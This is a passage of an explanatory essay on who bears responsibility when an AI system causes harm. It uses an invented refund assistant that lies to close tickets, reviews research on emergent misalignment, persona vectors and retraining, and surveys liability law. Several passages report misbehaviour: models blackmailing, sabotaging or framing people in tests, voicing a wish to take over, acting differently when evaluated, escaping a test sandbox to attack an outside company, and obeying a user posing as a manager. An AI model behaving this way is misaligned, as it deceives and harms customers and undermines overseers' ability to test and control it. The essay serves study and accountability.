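*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a 2023 lawsuit in which the families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm that, they say, denied necessary care. They allege that the company knew 90% of the algorithm's denials were wrong and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If the families are right, fixing the algorithm would stop the wrong denials, but the company would still have to explain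 why it kept using the algorithm when it knew about the errors.

Retraining could also replace accountability in a looser sense, if people accepted it and lost interest in the company. The evidence is mildly reassuring, because people who want to punish a machine also want to punish its maker, and punishing the machine tends to leave them dissatisfied. An announcement that the model has been reformed may therefore fail to calm them, though it might still persuade them that the matter is closed.

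However, dissatisfied people don't necessarily blame the company. The mock jurors often moved blame to the user or the victim, and Eng and Yam tested in an additional study whether people dissatisfied after punishing a machine take out their anger on innocent bystanders. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) found that people redirected blame to other parties as human drivers and soldiers became less involved in a harm. When people are first angry at the model, somebody needs to direct that anger to the people who made the relevant decisions.

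Killoran and Park propose a way to do this. They agree that an AI system cannot be responsible and that treating it as responsible lets institutions off. But they think that investigators should read blame directed at an AI system as a sign of what went wrong, and they sort it into three kinds:

- **Ignorance**, as in "I don't know how it works", suggests that the system or its design lacks transparency.
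- **Diminished control**, as in "I couldn't change what it decided", suggests that the system has taken too much authority away from people.
- **Condemnation**, as in "it should never allow that to happen", suggests that its design, training or use let it cross a moral boundary.

A customer who complains that the refund assistant lied is condemning it, and an investigator should then look at the reward for closed tickets. A customer who complains that no human would look at the payment record is describing a loss of control, which points to the shop's decision to leave the assistant unsupervised. Retraining addresses only the complaint about lying. Killoran and Park have not shown that complaints reliably identify the decision at fault, and an angry customer may well not know what it was. But a company that collected such complaints after announcing a fix would at least learn what its customers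 thought was still wrong.

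## Whether models have dispositions that can be reformed

A customer who complains that the refund assistant lied may help investigators find a bad reward, but she is also describing the assistant, perhaps accurately. If the assistant generally tends to mislead people, readers learn more about what to expect from a notice that calls it dishonest than from one that mentions only refund messages. Defenders of reform descriptions need to show that models have such tendencies and that retraining can change them. The evidence that models have them is fairly good, but the evidence that retraining changes them is mixed, and the results depend heavily on how the developer retrains the model.

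### Predicting a system from its aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, people calculate its behavior using the physics of its parts. From the design stance, they assume that it will do what its maker built it to do. From the intentional stance, they treat it as having beliefs and aims, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those. Dennett's usual example was a chess computer. A person playing against it cannot calculate its next move from its circuits, but can assume that it wants to win and will therefore take an undefended queen.

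Dennett thought the intentional stance was justified whenever it predicts behaviour better than the alternatives do. It adds nothing for a thermostat, because "it wants the room to be warm" predicts no more than a description of the switch does. He also thought there was no deeper fact about whether a chess computer really wants to win. Many philosophers reject this second claim, but the defence of reform descriptions does not depend on it.

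In the refund case, we can predict from the reward alone that the assistant will send messages that keep customers from writing back, including ones with invented delivery dates. Calling the assistant dishonest is useful only if it helps us predict false statements that the reward does not, such as made-up sales figures in a report to the shop's manager, where there is no ticket to close. If those reports are accurate, the reward predicts the assistant's behavior better than the label "dishonest" does.

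A model has a learned disposition to deceive if its training has led it to make false statements unusually often across many situations in which they would serve some purpose. The disposition exists even when nothing triggers it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Having a disposition doesn't require consciousness or imply guilt, since arsenic is disposed to kill but isn't guilty of anything. Describing a fix as reform implies both that the model was a wrongdoer and that its character has changed, and evidence about dispositions can support only the claim that it changed.

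### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues retrained language models to answer simple programming requests with code that had security holes. The models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions models saying they wanted to harm humans or take over the world. In this effect, called emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour of many kinds.

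*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes work by later researchers who got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. The effect appeared in three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), and a single rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to a model's weights, was enough to cause it. The retrained models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, unlike jailbroken models, which have been prompted to ignore their safety training.

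Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, but training on the same code doesn't have this effect if the user in each example explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that training on an answer makes the model more like the character who would give it. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably malicious or incompetent, while someone who writes one on request is following instructions. The researchers compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

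Rewarding an assistant for sending false refund messages may make it more like a clerk who sends them, and such a clerk probably lies about other things too.

However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the same narrow training led to much worse answers on some questions than on others. They could partly predict which questions these would be from the model's internal activity when it read them before the narrow training. So the training seems to have built on differences that were already there, and describing the model with a single word like "evil" or "dishonest" leaves out a good deal of variation.

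### Traits inside the network

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can compare a model's activations when it displays a trait and when it doesn't, and the average difference gives a direction that represents the trait. They can then push the activations along that direction, which is called steering, and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the direction is a cause of the behaviour and not just correlated with it.

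In 2025 research with Anthropic, Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions of this kind, which they called persona vectors, for evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues report that steering with a persona vector induces the trait and that training data can strengthen or weaken it.

Researchers at OpenAI found something similar that year in versions of GPT-4o that narrow training had misaligned. One internal feature, which they named the "toxic persona", controlled the misbehaviour more than any other, and steering with it could increase or suppress the misbehaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's pretraining text, so the narrow training probably strengthened a pattern that the model already had.

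Zhang and colleagues compared activations before and after narrow training. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with the changes on unrelated test questions, which is roughly what one would expect if a single tendency produced both.

A developer can use persona vectors to measure a trait before and after a fix. But a high reading does not prove that the trait is in the weights, because a system prompt or a few examples in the conversation can also raise the reading. A developer would have to measure the trait under several different instructions. Marks and colleagues add that the representations researchers can interpret may be disproportionately the human-like ones that a model learned from human text. If so, this research makes models look more like people than they are.

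### What changed Claude's behaviour in tests

Kutasov and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether a developer can reform a model. They retrained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and compared the results on three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour and the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

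| What the training examples showed | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

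In the first set of examples, the AI always behaved well but often didn't discuss why. To get more ethical reasoning, the researchers generated examples with added instructions, such as that the model was deeply opposed to deception, and removed those instructions before training. The advice examples were the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI. They still worked as well as 28 times as much test-like text, and they produced the best results on a separate automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

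In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about those values and on stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at the blackmail test. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are the strongest support for describing fixes as reform, because thinking about the model in human-like terms led engineers to a better fix. Someone who saw only a defect in one test would have trained the model on more cases like it, which was the least effective approach per token. But the reasons were sentences in the model's answers, and nobody has shown that the model acts well because of them. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why some of their methods work.

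They also do not believe that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages cheating. The refund assistant was trained with such a reward. Its developer could train it on many essays about honesty, but if it were still rewarded for closed tickets with no check of the payments, the false confirmations might well come back.

Other fixes have also worked outside the conditions they were developed in. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised retraining methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

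Models can learn different things from the same good examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about how they should behave, then on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if their documents differed. A developer that has trained its assistant on honest answers about refunds therefore has to test whether the assistant became honest or only learned a rule about refunds.

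### Fixes that stay narrow

In December 2026, seven months after the work on teaching reasons, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic and co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, so he does not reject talk of character.

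His remark fits the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who saw both outcomes. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A company that relied only on the blackmail test could have wrongly announced, in good faith, that Sonnet 4.5 had reformed.

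A fix can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge behind something like a backdoor, a hidden switch that changes a model's behaviour. Knowledge is different from a disposition, since a reformed forger still knows how to forge. But if training can hide knowledge this way, it may also be able to hide a tendency, and a test that doesn't trigger the switch would miss it.

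### The character and the network

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. In their example, a person playing twenty questions thinks of an object and sticks with it, but a chatbot never settles on one. When it has to reveal its object, it can name a different one each time the user regenerates the reply, and each will fit its earlier answers. Similarly, a chatbot that makes false statements may be playing a character who lies, without anything behind the character that intends to deceive.

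Marks and colleagues accept much of this account but think it supports human-like descriptions. They distinguish the network from the Assistant, the character whose replies the network generates. They think it is questionable to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but as reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant as to a character in a novel, and doing so helps predict what the Assistant will do next. On this view, "Our assistant was dishonest" would describe the character, which may be what customers need to know about, since they deal with the character. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains, and whether the network might have aims of its own.

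On the role-play account, reform could also fail because the network can play a character other than the one the developer improved. In the research-sabotage test, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Models they had trained on documents about Claude's values also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. An online shop will probably give its refund assistant its own name, so the shop should test the assistant under that name rather than rely on the developer's results for Claude or any other character.

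Conversations can also change the character. Marks and colleagues cite research in which emotional conversations made models behave less like their usual assistant persona.

A model can have a disposition even if its behaviour changes with the prompt. Fragile glass survives a fall onto a pillow, and many honest people lie to spare a friend's feelings. The changes need to follow a pattern that people can describe and use for prediction. In a podcast summary, Qureshi reports that Claude gave lower estimates of the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst when users mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. The answer depended on the prompt, but "biased towards its developer" describes the pattern well and suggests other questions to test.

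Some model behaviour does not fit any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions. That description is much more useful to anyone who has to fix the behaviour than calling it dishonest, which would predict very little.

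### Whether human-like words misstate the mechanism

Critics of agentive wording worry that it leads people to believe in intentions that are not there. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) warn that users may take human-like output for a sign of real emotion or intent and then trust a system too much. Their method also shows that a chatbot's descriptions of itself prove little. When they asked some older OpenAI models directly about inner states, the models often denied having any, so the researchers reworded the questions or asked the models to play a role. The apology that Grok produced on request was similarly weak evidence, and so would be a statement from the refund assistant that it now values honesty.

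A small experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how a natural description of a model's behavior can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. It would be natural to say that the model was deliberately misleading dangerous users, but a model that did so every time would have scored close to zero.

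The researchers traced the errors to a feature connected with refusing requests. Together with features that detect harm, it made parts of the network attend less to the correct option. Weakening that feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. The model seems to have lost track of the right answer more than it chose to conceal it. These were preliminary findings about an old model, but an engineer who started by assuming the model had lied might have spent a long time looking for a plan to deceive.

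The post *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* questions whether human traits will keep predicting how models behave. Developers now train models heavily with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which is very different from how people learn. The post therefore argues that Claude's character is unlikely to resemble that of a person with the same quirks. If so, a model that seems honest in some situations may not be honest in others, even though honest people tend to be honest in most things.

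Defenders can reply that critics often assume too much as well. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue that there is no settled account of what AI systems are or how to interpret their output. They conclude that institutions have not earned the authority to treat every human-like interpretation as the user's mistake. But they take no position on whether such interpretations are correct, and they write about users whom institutions dismiss, not companies describing their own products. Their argument is a good reason not to ban the word "dishonest", but a company that uses the word still needs evidence for it.

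Lindsey has a more practical reason to keep some of this vocabulary. He writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that researchers increasingly need to look inside the model to find out, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The word "thinking" is useful because investigators can use it to decide what to look for and then check the activations.

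### Three checks

Much of this disagreement is about particular cases, and a developer can test those. The evidence suggests three checks before a company describes a fix as reform:

1. **The behaviour appears across contexts.** The model does it on different subjects and tasks, including some where the original reward or instruction gives it no reason to.
2. **It persists when the instructions change.** The model still does it under a different system prompt or another name.
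3. **Retraining changes it beyond the trained cases.** The behaviour also becomes rarer in situations unlike the new training examples.

The first two checks show whether the model has a disposition, and the third shows whether the developer has changed it. A model can pass the first two and fail the third. It is then reasonable to say that the model was dishonest, but false to say that it has learned to be honest.

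The table applies the checks to the refund case and to two other invented faults. In one, the shop's system prompt contains an instruction to tell every customer that a refund is on its way. In the other, the assistant gives customers' addresses to anyone who asks, because the shop forgot to install a filter that removes addresses.

| Fault and fix | Across contexts | When instructions change | Beyond the trained cases |
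|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reward, fixed by retraining | Needs testing | Probably persists | Needs testing |
| Bad instruction, fixed by deleting it | Only where the instruction applies | Stops | No retraining took place |
| Missing filter, fixed by adding one | Possibly | May persist | No retraining took place |

The developer should check whether the refund assistant also makes false statements when no ticket is at stake, as in its reports to the manager. If it doesn't, it has learned a fairly narrow habit of sending whatever keeps customers quiet, and a description of the repair that names the reward is enough. The developer can fairly say that retraining made the assistant more honest only if the assistant also misled people outside refund messages and does so less often after retraining.

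The false confirmations stop once the company deletes the instruction from the system prompt, so the model had no tendency to send them and there was nothing to reform. The same would be true of most faults that a company fixes by editing a prompt. But another model might have refused to deceive customers on command. If this one obeys many different instructions to deceive, its obedience is a disposition, and deleting one of those instructions doesn't remove it. Grok's response to its instructions in July 2025 raised the question of whether its training had given it a similar disposition.

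Adding the missing filter is the easiest fix to misdescribe, because the model may well have a real tendency to reveal addresses. The filter blocks the addresses before they reach anybody, but the model goes on producing them. A notice that the assistant "has learned to respect privacy" would therefore be false, even though customers would stop seeing addresses, as the notice led them to expect. If the filter failed, the addresses would appear again.

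The checks rely on tests, and models can behave differently when they are being tested. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds certain notes to its code only during evaluations. The model then added the notes when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Developers should therefore compare test results with records of ordinary conversations.

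A company that has done all this can report the result without claiming that its model understands anything. In the refund notice, it might write that the assistant's rate of false statements fell from 12% to 1% in conversations unlike those used for retraining. These figures are hypothetical, but an outside auditor could check real ones.

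## Owners, employers and parents: holding the maker responsible for an agent's conduct

Suppose an auditor finds that the refund assistant misled people in many situations, so "dishonest" is a fair description of it. Step 3 of the worry is that people then hold the developer less responsible by as much as they hold the model responsible. The experiments give little evidence that people do this, but they might still be justified in doing it. Courts have dealt for centuries with harm done by animals, employees, children and slaves, all of whom act on their own, and have rarely excused an owner or employer because the one who did the harm behaved badly.

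### Dividing responsibility and bearing it in full

If two lifeguards are watching a pool and a swimmer gets into trouble, each has a full duty to go in, and adding a third lifeguard would not reduce it. In practice each may wait for the others, which is a good reason to agree beforehand who does what.

The developer's preventive responsibility to change the reward does not shrink because the shop could also hold back the confirmations. Blame is similar, since having an accomplice does not make a burglar less guilty.

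With money, the victim's loss is a fixed sum, but several parties can each owe all of it. Suppose a customer is missing an $80 refund, and a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the shop and 20% to the model. If each pays only its own share, she gets $64, because the model has no money. If the developer and the shop each owe her the full $80, she can collect it from either of them, though only once, and assigning some responsibility to the model doesn't reduce what she gets. Step 3 is therefore correct only if each party owes just its own share.

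### Tigers and oxen

When a pet tiger bites a neighbour, nobody thinks the tiger did wrong. Its keeper has to pay for the injury, even if the cage and lock were sound. She chose to expose her neighbours to an unusual danger, and having to pay for every injury gives her a reason to ask whether she should keep a tiger at all.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that developers of the most advanced AI systems should be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm their systems cause whether or not they were careless. He compares developing these systems to keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite, which the law counts as "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful.

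In August 2026, The Economist's *Should AI labs … be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* (2026) discussed the proposal after several organisations had disclosed that AI models had attacked outsiders during tests of their hacking skills. One OpenAI model had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company. An insurer told The Economist that American law relies on intention, so if no human meant to hack anyone, there may have been no crime. Strict liability avoids that problem because a court could order the developer to pay without deciding whether the developer, the model or anyone else was at fault.

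The comparison suits a hacking model better than a refund assistant, which is more like a working animal. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist, argues in *The New Breed* (2021) that people should compare robots with animals rather than humans. People have worked with oxen, horses and dogs for thousands of years and have long held owners responsible for the damage their animals cause, even though the animals make their own decisions. Darling also notes that European courts once put pigs and other animals on trial, and she warns against doing the same to robots. A court that punished the animal could close the case without asking whether a person was at fault.

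### Employees and children

When a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the driver and the employer are both liable, and the cyclist can normally claim full compensation from either. Lawyers call the employer's responsibility for the driver's wrongdoing vicarious liability. The employer profits from the deliveries, can usually afford to pay, and can change how its drivers work.

This precedent is the hardest to reconcile with step 3. An employee is a full moral agent, who can understand a rule and choose to break it, yet employers have to pay when their staff are clearly at fault. If blaming the agent relieved the party behind it of responsibility, employers would escape liability in those cases.

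Employers' liability has one exception. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) explains that a company answers for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly in its interests. If a driver uses the company van for a robbery on a day off, the employer will probably not have to pay. A developer might say something similar about a model that "went rogue". But the exception, which doesn't cover the keeper of an escaped tiger, makes sense for employers because drivers have lives and aims outside work. A model in its developer's own test is always working for the developer.

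The rules for parents vary more. A six-year-old who breaks a window has done something naughty, but few people would hold the child fully responsible. Under English and American common law, parents have to pay only if they supervised the child badly. Many American states also have laws that make parents pay limited sums for damage their children cause deliberately. In France, parents may have to pay even if they did nothing wrong.

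The common-law rule for parents is the most lenient of these precedents toward the person in charge. Developers might want the same leniency, but a company that sells a customer-service model has no comparable claim to it. Parents do not raise children for profit, and children need some freedom to make mistakes if they are to grow up.

### Slaves in Roman law

Roman law treated enslaved people as property, although they could plan, trade and commit crimes. Some legal scholars have drawn on it for ideas about robots because it let people sue an owner over the acts of a capable agent. The comparison concerns only the owner's liability and does not justify slavery.

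If a slave stole or damaged something, the victim could sue the owner, who had to either pay the damages or hand over the slave. Even if the slave was entirely to blame, the owner lost either money or a valuable worker. A developer that retrains its model loses neither, since it keeps the model and improves it. Handing over the model would not work either, because the developer would still have a copy and the customers want refunds.

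Owners also let some slaves run businesses with a fund called the *peculium*, which legally remained the owner's property. The slave's creditors could sue the owner, but usually only for as much as the fund contained after the owner had deducted anything the slave owed him. But an owner who had authorised a particular deal, or had appointed the slave to manage a shop, was liable for the whole debt.

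Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher, has discussed giving robots a digital version of the fund. It would guarantee victims some money but also limit what they could claim. If the refund assistant had a fund of $50,000 and the missing refunds came to $400,000, customers would receive an eighth of what they were owed. Under the Roman exception for shop managers, they would receive the full amount, because the shop had put the assistant in charge of its customers.

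### What happens when the bad character was known

The precedents for owners, employers and parents mostly suggest that a company would be worse off for saying that its model had a bad character, although critics of describing AI fixes as reform expect the company to benefit.

| Who did the harm | If the person in charge knew of the bad character or conduct |
|---|---|
| Wild animal | The keeper owes the full amount in any case |
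| Dog | Under the traditional common-law rule, the owner owes the full amount even if careful |
| Employee | The employer still owes the full amount, and may also be at fault for hiring or keeping the employee |
| Child | The parents are more likely to be at fault for poor supervision |
| Roman slave | An owner who knew of the wrong and could have stopped it lost the option of handing over the slave |

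The rule for dogs is often called the one-bite rule, although a dog that had only snapped at people could also count as dangerous. If an owner told the neighbours that his dog had always been a biter, they could use his statement as evidence against him.

A company that writes "our assistant was dishonest" is in a similar position, at least from then on. If the assistant later invents delivery dates, the company can hardly claim it didn't know its model might mislead customers. The company admits much less if its notice mentions only false refund messages, so a cautious lawyer would probably prefer that wording.

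The notice is weak evidence that the company knew of the tendency before the first incident, because the company may have discovered it only by investigating afterwards. Similarly, an owner whose dog has been gentle for years has a better excuse the first time it bites someone than the second.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

These legal rules mainly determine who pays. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) asks why someone who is blameless should do anything more. In his example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

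Goetze explains this by what he calls moral entanglement. The parents' past choices helped to make the child what it is, and nobody can say exactly where their influence ends and the child's own agency begins. Developers are entangled with their models in the same way, because they choose the data, design the reward and decide when the training is good enough. When a model does harm, they should therefore apologise, compensate the victims, explain what happened and adjust the system, even if they were not at fault.

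The reform notice in the refund case is like parents announcing that their child was naughty and has promised to be good, when they have not yet helped the cousin the child harmed. In *Moral entanglement*, Goetze (2021) distinguishes between accepting fault, taking on obligations and fulfilling them. A company that disputes its fault can still do the other two, for instance by refunding the customers on the day it discovers the problem.

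Goetze also denies that retraining a model holds it responsible. He likens it to retraining a dangerous animal, "such as a poorly raised dog". The comparison is apt, and it also raises the question of whether the developer is responsible, as the person who raised the dog might be.

His account has two weaknesses. He accepts that no human is clearly to blame when an autonomous system does harm, which is too generous to a developer that never checked the payment records. He also thinks entanglement is stronger when the role matters more to someone's identity, so an engineer who doesn't care much about her job would have less reason to put things right, which seems backwards. His other argument, that developers are in the best position to foresee and correct harm, does not depend on how anyone feels about the job.

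Goetze writes about individual professionals, but a company chose the reward for closed tickets, perhaps over several meetings and without any one person deciding. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organised groups are moral agents and can be responsible over and above their members. Holding a company responsible in this sense adds a responsible party without clearing its executives. People are used to blaming both a bank and its directors for the same scandal.

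In later work, List draws a parallel between companies and AI systems. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents, or if somebody has agreed to take on the liability, or both. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring moral AI demands too much of the technology. He adds that agreements to transfer liability work only because people already accept rules for holding groups responsible. If he is right, liability depends mainly on those existing rules, and a company can be held to them whether or not its model is a moral agent.

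### What blaming the model could achieve

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, defend blaming machines more directly. They have in mind systems that are agents in a minimal sense, with something like beliefs and goals on which they act. They leave open whether such systems deserve blame and ask whether blaming them would still do any good. They go through the purposes that blame serves among people:

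- Retribution probably fails, because it is hard to see how blame could hurt a machine. Altehenger and Menges do not think that hurting the guilty is valuable anyway.
- Blame could change a system's behaviour if the system learned from complaints, or if a human supervisor reviewed them and adjusted it.
- Current systems cannot take part in a moral conversation about what they did. But people can have that conversation among themselves, as they do about slaveholders who died long ago.
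- Pedestrians can protest against a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed above their safety, whether or not the car understands them.
- Blaming the car also signals to victims and bystanders what the speaker stands for.
- People can adjust their relationship with a system that lets them down, for instance by no longer relying on it.

They conclude that people have some reason to blame AI systems, though other considerations can outweigh it. They accept as valid the worry that this could let the designer or the company "off the hook too easily", but answer that sometimes people should blame only the company, and sometimes nobody besides the AI is blameworthy. In other cases, blaming the machine may be justified despite this worry, for example when a victim needs support immediately and the real culprit is absent.

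They concede a lot to the critics in their first answer, but nothing on their list requires anyone to stop blaming the company. A pedestrian can protest against both the car and its manufacturer. When a human supervisor makes the adjustments, blame changes the machine only if the people who run it hear about it.

Victims and bystanders also have most of these purposes. A customer who calls the refund assistant a liar is standing up for herself, but a developer that calls its own model dishonest isn't standing up for anyone, and it gives up very little by signalling that it cares about honesty. The argument therefore justifies a customer's angry accusation better than it justifies a company's notice.

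Altehenger and Menges are also rather optimistic in expecting a system that has learned from blame to change its behaviour "accordingly", without the weakness of will that troubles people. Retraining can fix only the tested behaviour, as Kutasov and colleagues saw, and this is at least as serious a problem as weakness of will.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, go further and argue that an AI system can deserve blame for its "quality of will", which is roughly what it cares about when it acts. Many philosophers would disagree. But even if the paper is right, the model would be like the careless driver, whose guilt does not reduce what the employer owes the cyclist.

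### When the model takes the company's place

Responsibility could shift away from the maker if the law made the model itself the one to sue. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned against this in 2017, after the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots. A legal person is anything with legal rights and duties, such as a company. Bryson and her co-authors feared that people would use robots with this status to avoid the consequences of their own actions.

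Their example is the International Tin Council, which a group of governments set up and used to try to control the tin market. The price collapsed and the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the governments, but the British courts held that the creditors had a claim only against the Council. Courts can sometimes look behind a company to the people who own it, but they seldom do. A robot could leave people with even less recourse, because money can leave its account as easily as it arrives, and nobody can send a robot to jail.

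This is the most damaging form of step 3, and the Roman fund was a milder one. But it happens because the law replaces one debtor with another, and calling a model dishonest does not do that. A judge can find that a model deceived customers and still order its developer to pay them. The danger is that the wording might make such a law seem natural.

Abbott and Sarch took the idea of punishing AI under criminal law more seriously than most. They begin with the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online marketplace. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police seized it along with its purchases. There were obviously humans behind that case, but Abbott and Sarch worry more about what they call Hard AI Crime, in which no identifiable person acted with criminal guilt. In their hypothetical, a program that buys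 class materials for students learns from online discussions to order radioactive material, and students die even though its makers had taken reasonable care.

They think there is a coherent case for punishing the program, partly because the law already punishes companies, which also have no minds of their own. Punishment could express condemnation and deter others. But they reject it because of the problems it could cause. Courts would have to work out what a machine intended, people might come to see AI systems as more human than they are, and systems given legal duties might gradually acquire rights.

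Abbott and Sarch would instead name a Responsible Person for each system. By default this would be the manufacturer or supplier for a commercial product, and otherwise the owner, developer or user. That person would answer for failing in their own duty to supervise the system, so no court would have to find the system guilty. A company that chose an employee for the role would have to choose an executive, because a junior employee could become a "fall guy". This requirement would also prevent the company from creating one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

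### The developer formed the character

These comparisons all break down because a developer has more control over how a model turns out. A dog's owner buys an animal whose instincts come from thousands of years of breeding. An employer hires adults whose characters are already formed, and can interview them but not remake them. Parents have more influence, but they cannot run a childhood again with different rewards and compare the results. A developer can do something very much like that, and it also chooses which version to release.

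The closest precedent for an AI developer is therefore someone who trains a dog to attack and then complains about its nasty temper. An accurate description of a model's bad character also reflects on the developer's work, because it means the harm was part of a wider pattern that came from training somebody designed.

This conclusion has two limits. First, developers who choose a model's training do not necessarily choose the traits it produces. The researchers who first saw models trained on insecure code become broadly malicious had not intended that result, although developers who repeat such training now have been warned. Second, a notice that the model has been reformed counts against the developer only with readers who know that a model's character comes from its training. A customer who thinks of the assistant as a clerk the company was unlucky to hire will judge the company too leniently,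 even if the notice is entirely true.

Suppose the developer publishes the weights of its refund assistant, and fraudsters retrain a copy to collect card numbers. The altered copy is dishonest, but the fraudsters made it so, and calling it dishonest counts against them. The developer is like a breeder who sold a gentle puppy to someone who taught it to bite. The developer is still responsible for publishing the weights, but not for the copy's dishonesty.

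Responsibility is harder to assign if the online shop retrains the assistant on its own chat logs and the assistant then starts to lie. The retraining may have caused the lying, or it may have brought out a tendency the model already had. To find out, investigators would have to test the model as it was before the shop retrained it. If both companies contributed, each can be fully responsible for its own part, and customers should not have to wait for their money while the companies argue over their shares.

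In the other test, nobody changes the weights. A user pretends to be a manager and persuades the assistant to send other customers' refunds to his account. The assistant's part in the theft does not make him less of a thief. Abbott and Sarch would hold such criminals responsible even for harm they could not foresee. In their example, hackers who use an AI system to steal currency unexpectedly bring down an electrical grid, and they would also be responsible for the outage.

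The developer may also be responsible, depending on how easily the assistant gave in. A bank that opened its vault to anyone who sounded confident would still have to answer to its depositors, even though the thief is guilty. If the thief found a rare trick after a thousand attempts, the developer may have done all that anyone could ask. But the developer should have found in testing that the assistant obeys almost anyone who claims to be a manager, if that is how it behaves.

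A company that wants to blame only the user has a strong reason not to discuss its model's character. In its January 2026 statement about Grok, X blamed the people who had asked for illegal images and did not mention how readily Grok had made them.

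## How the law treats the claim that the AI did it

X could blame its users in a statement in January 2026, but in court, a company that blames its users or its model needs a judge to accept this as a defence. In two well-known rulings, companies were held responsible for what their AI systems had told people, and a California statute bans one form of that defence. A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did, or that someone else was at fault. Explaining a failure too frankly may also damage its case.

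### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying their ticket, but the airline gave no reductions after a trip. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won $812.02, including interest and fees (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

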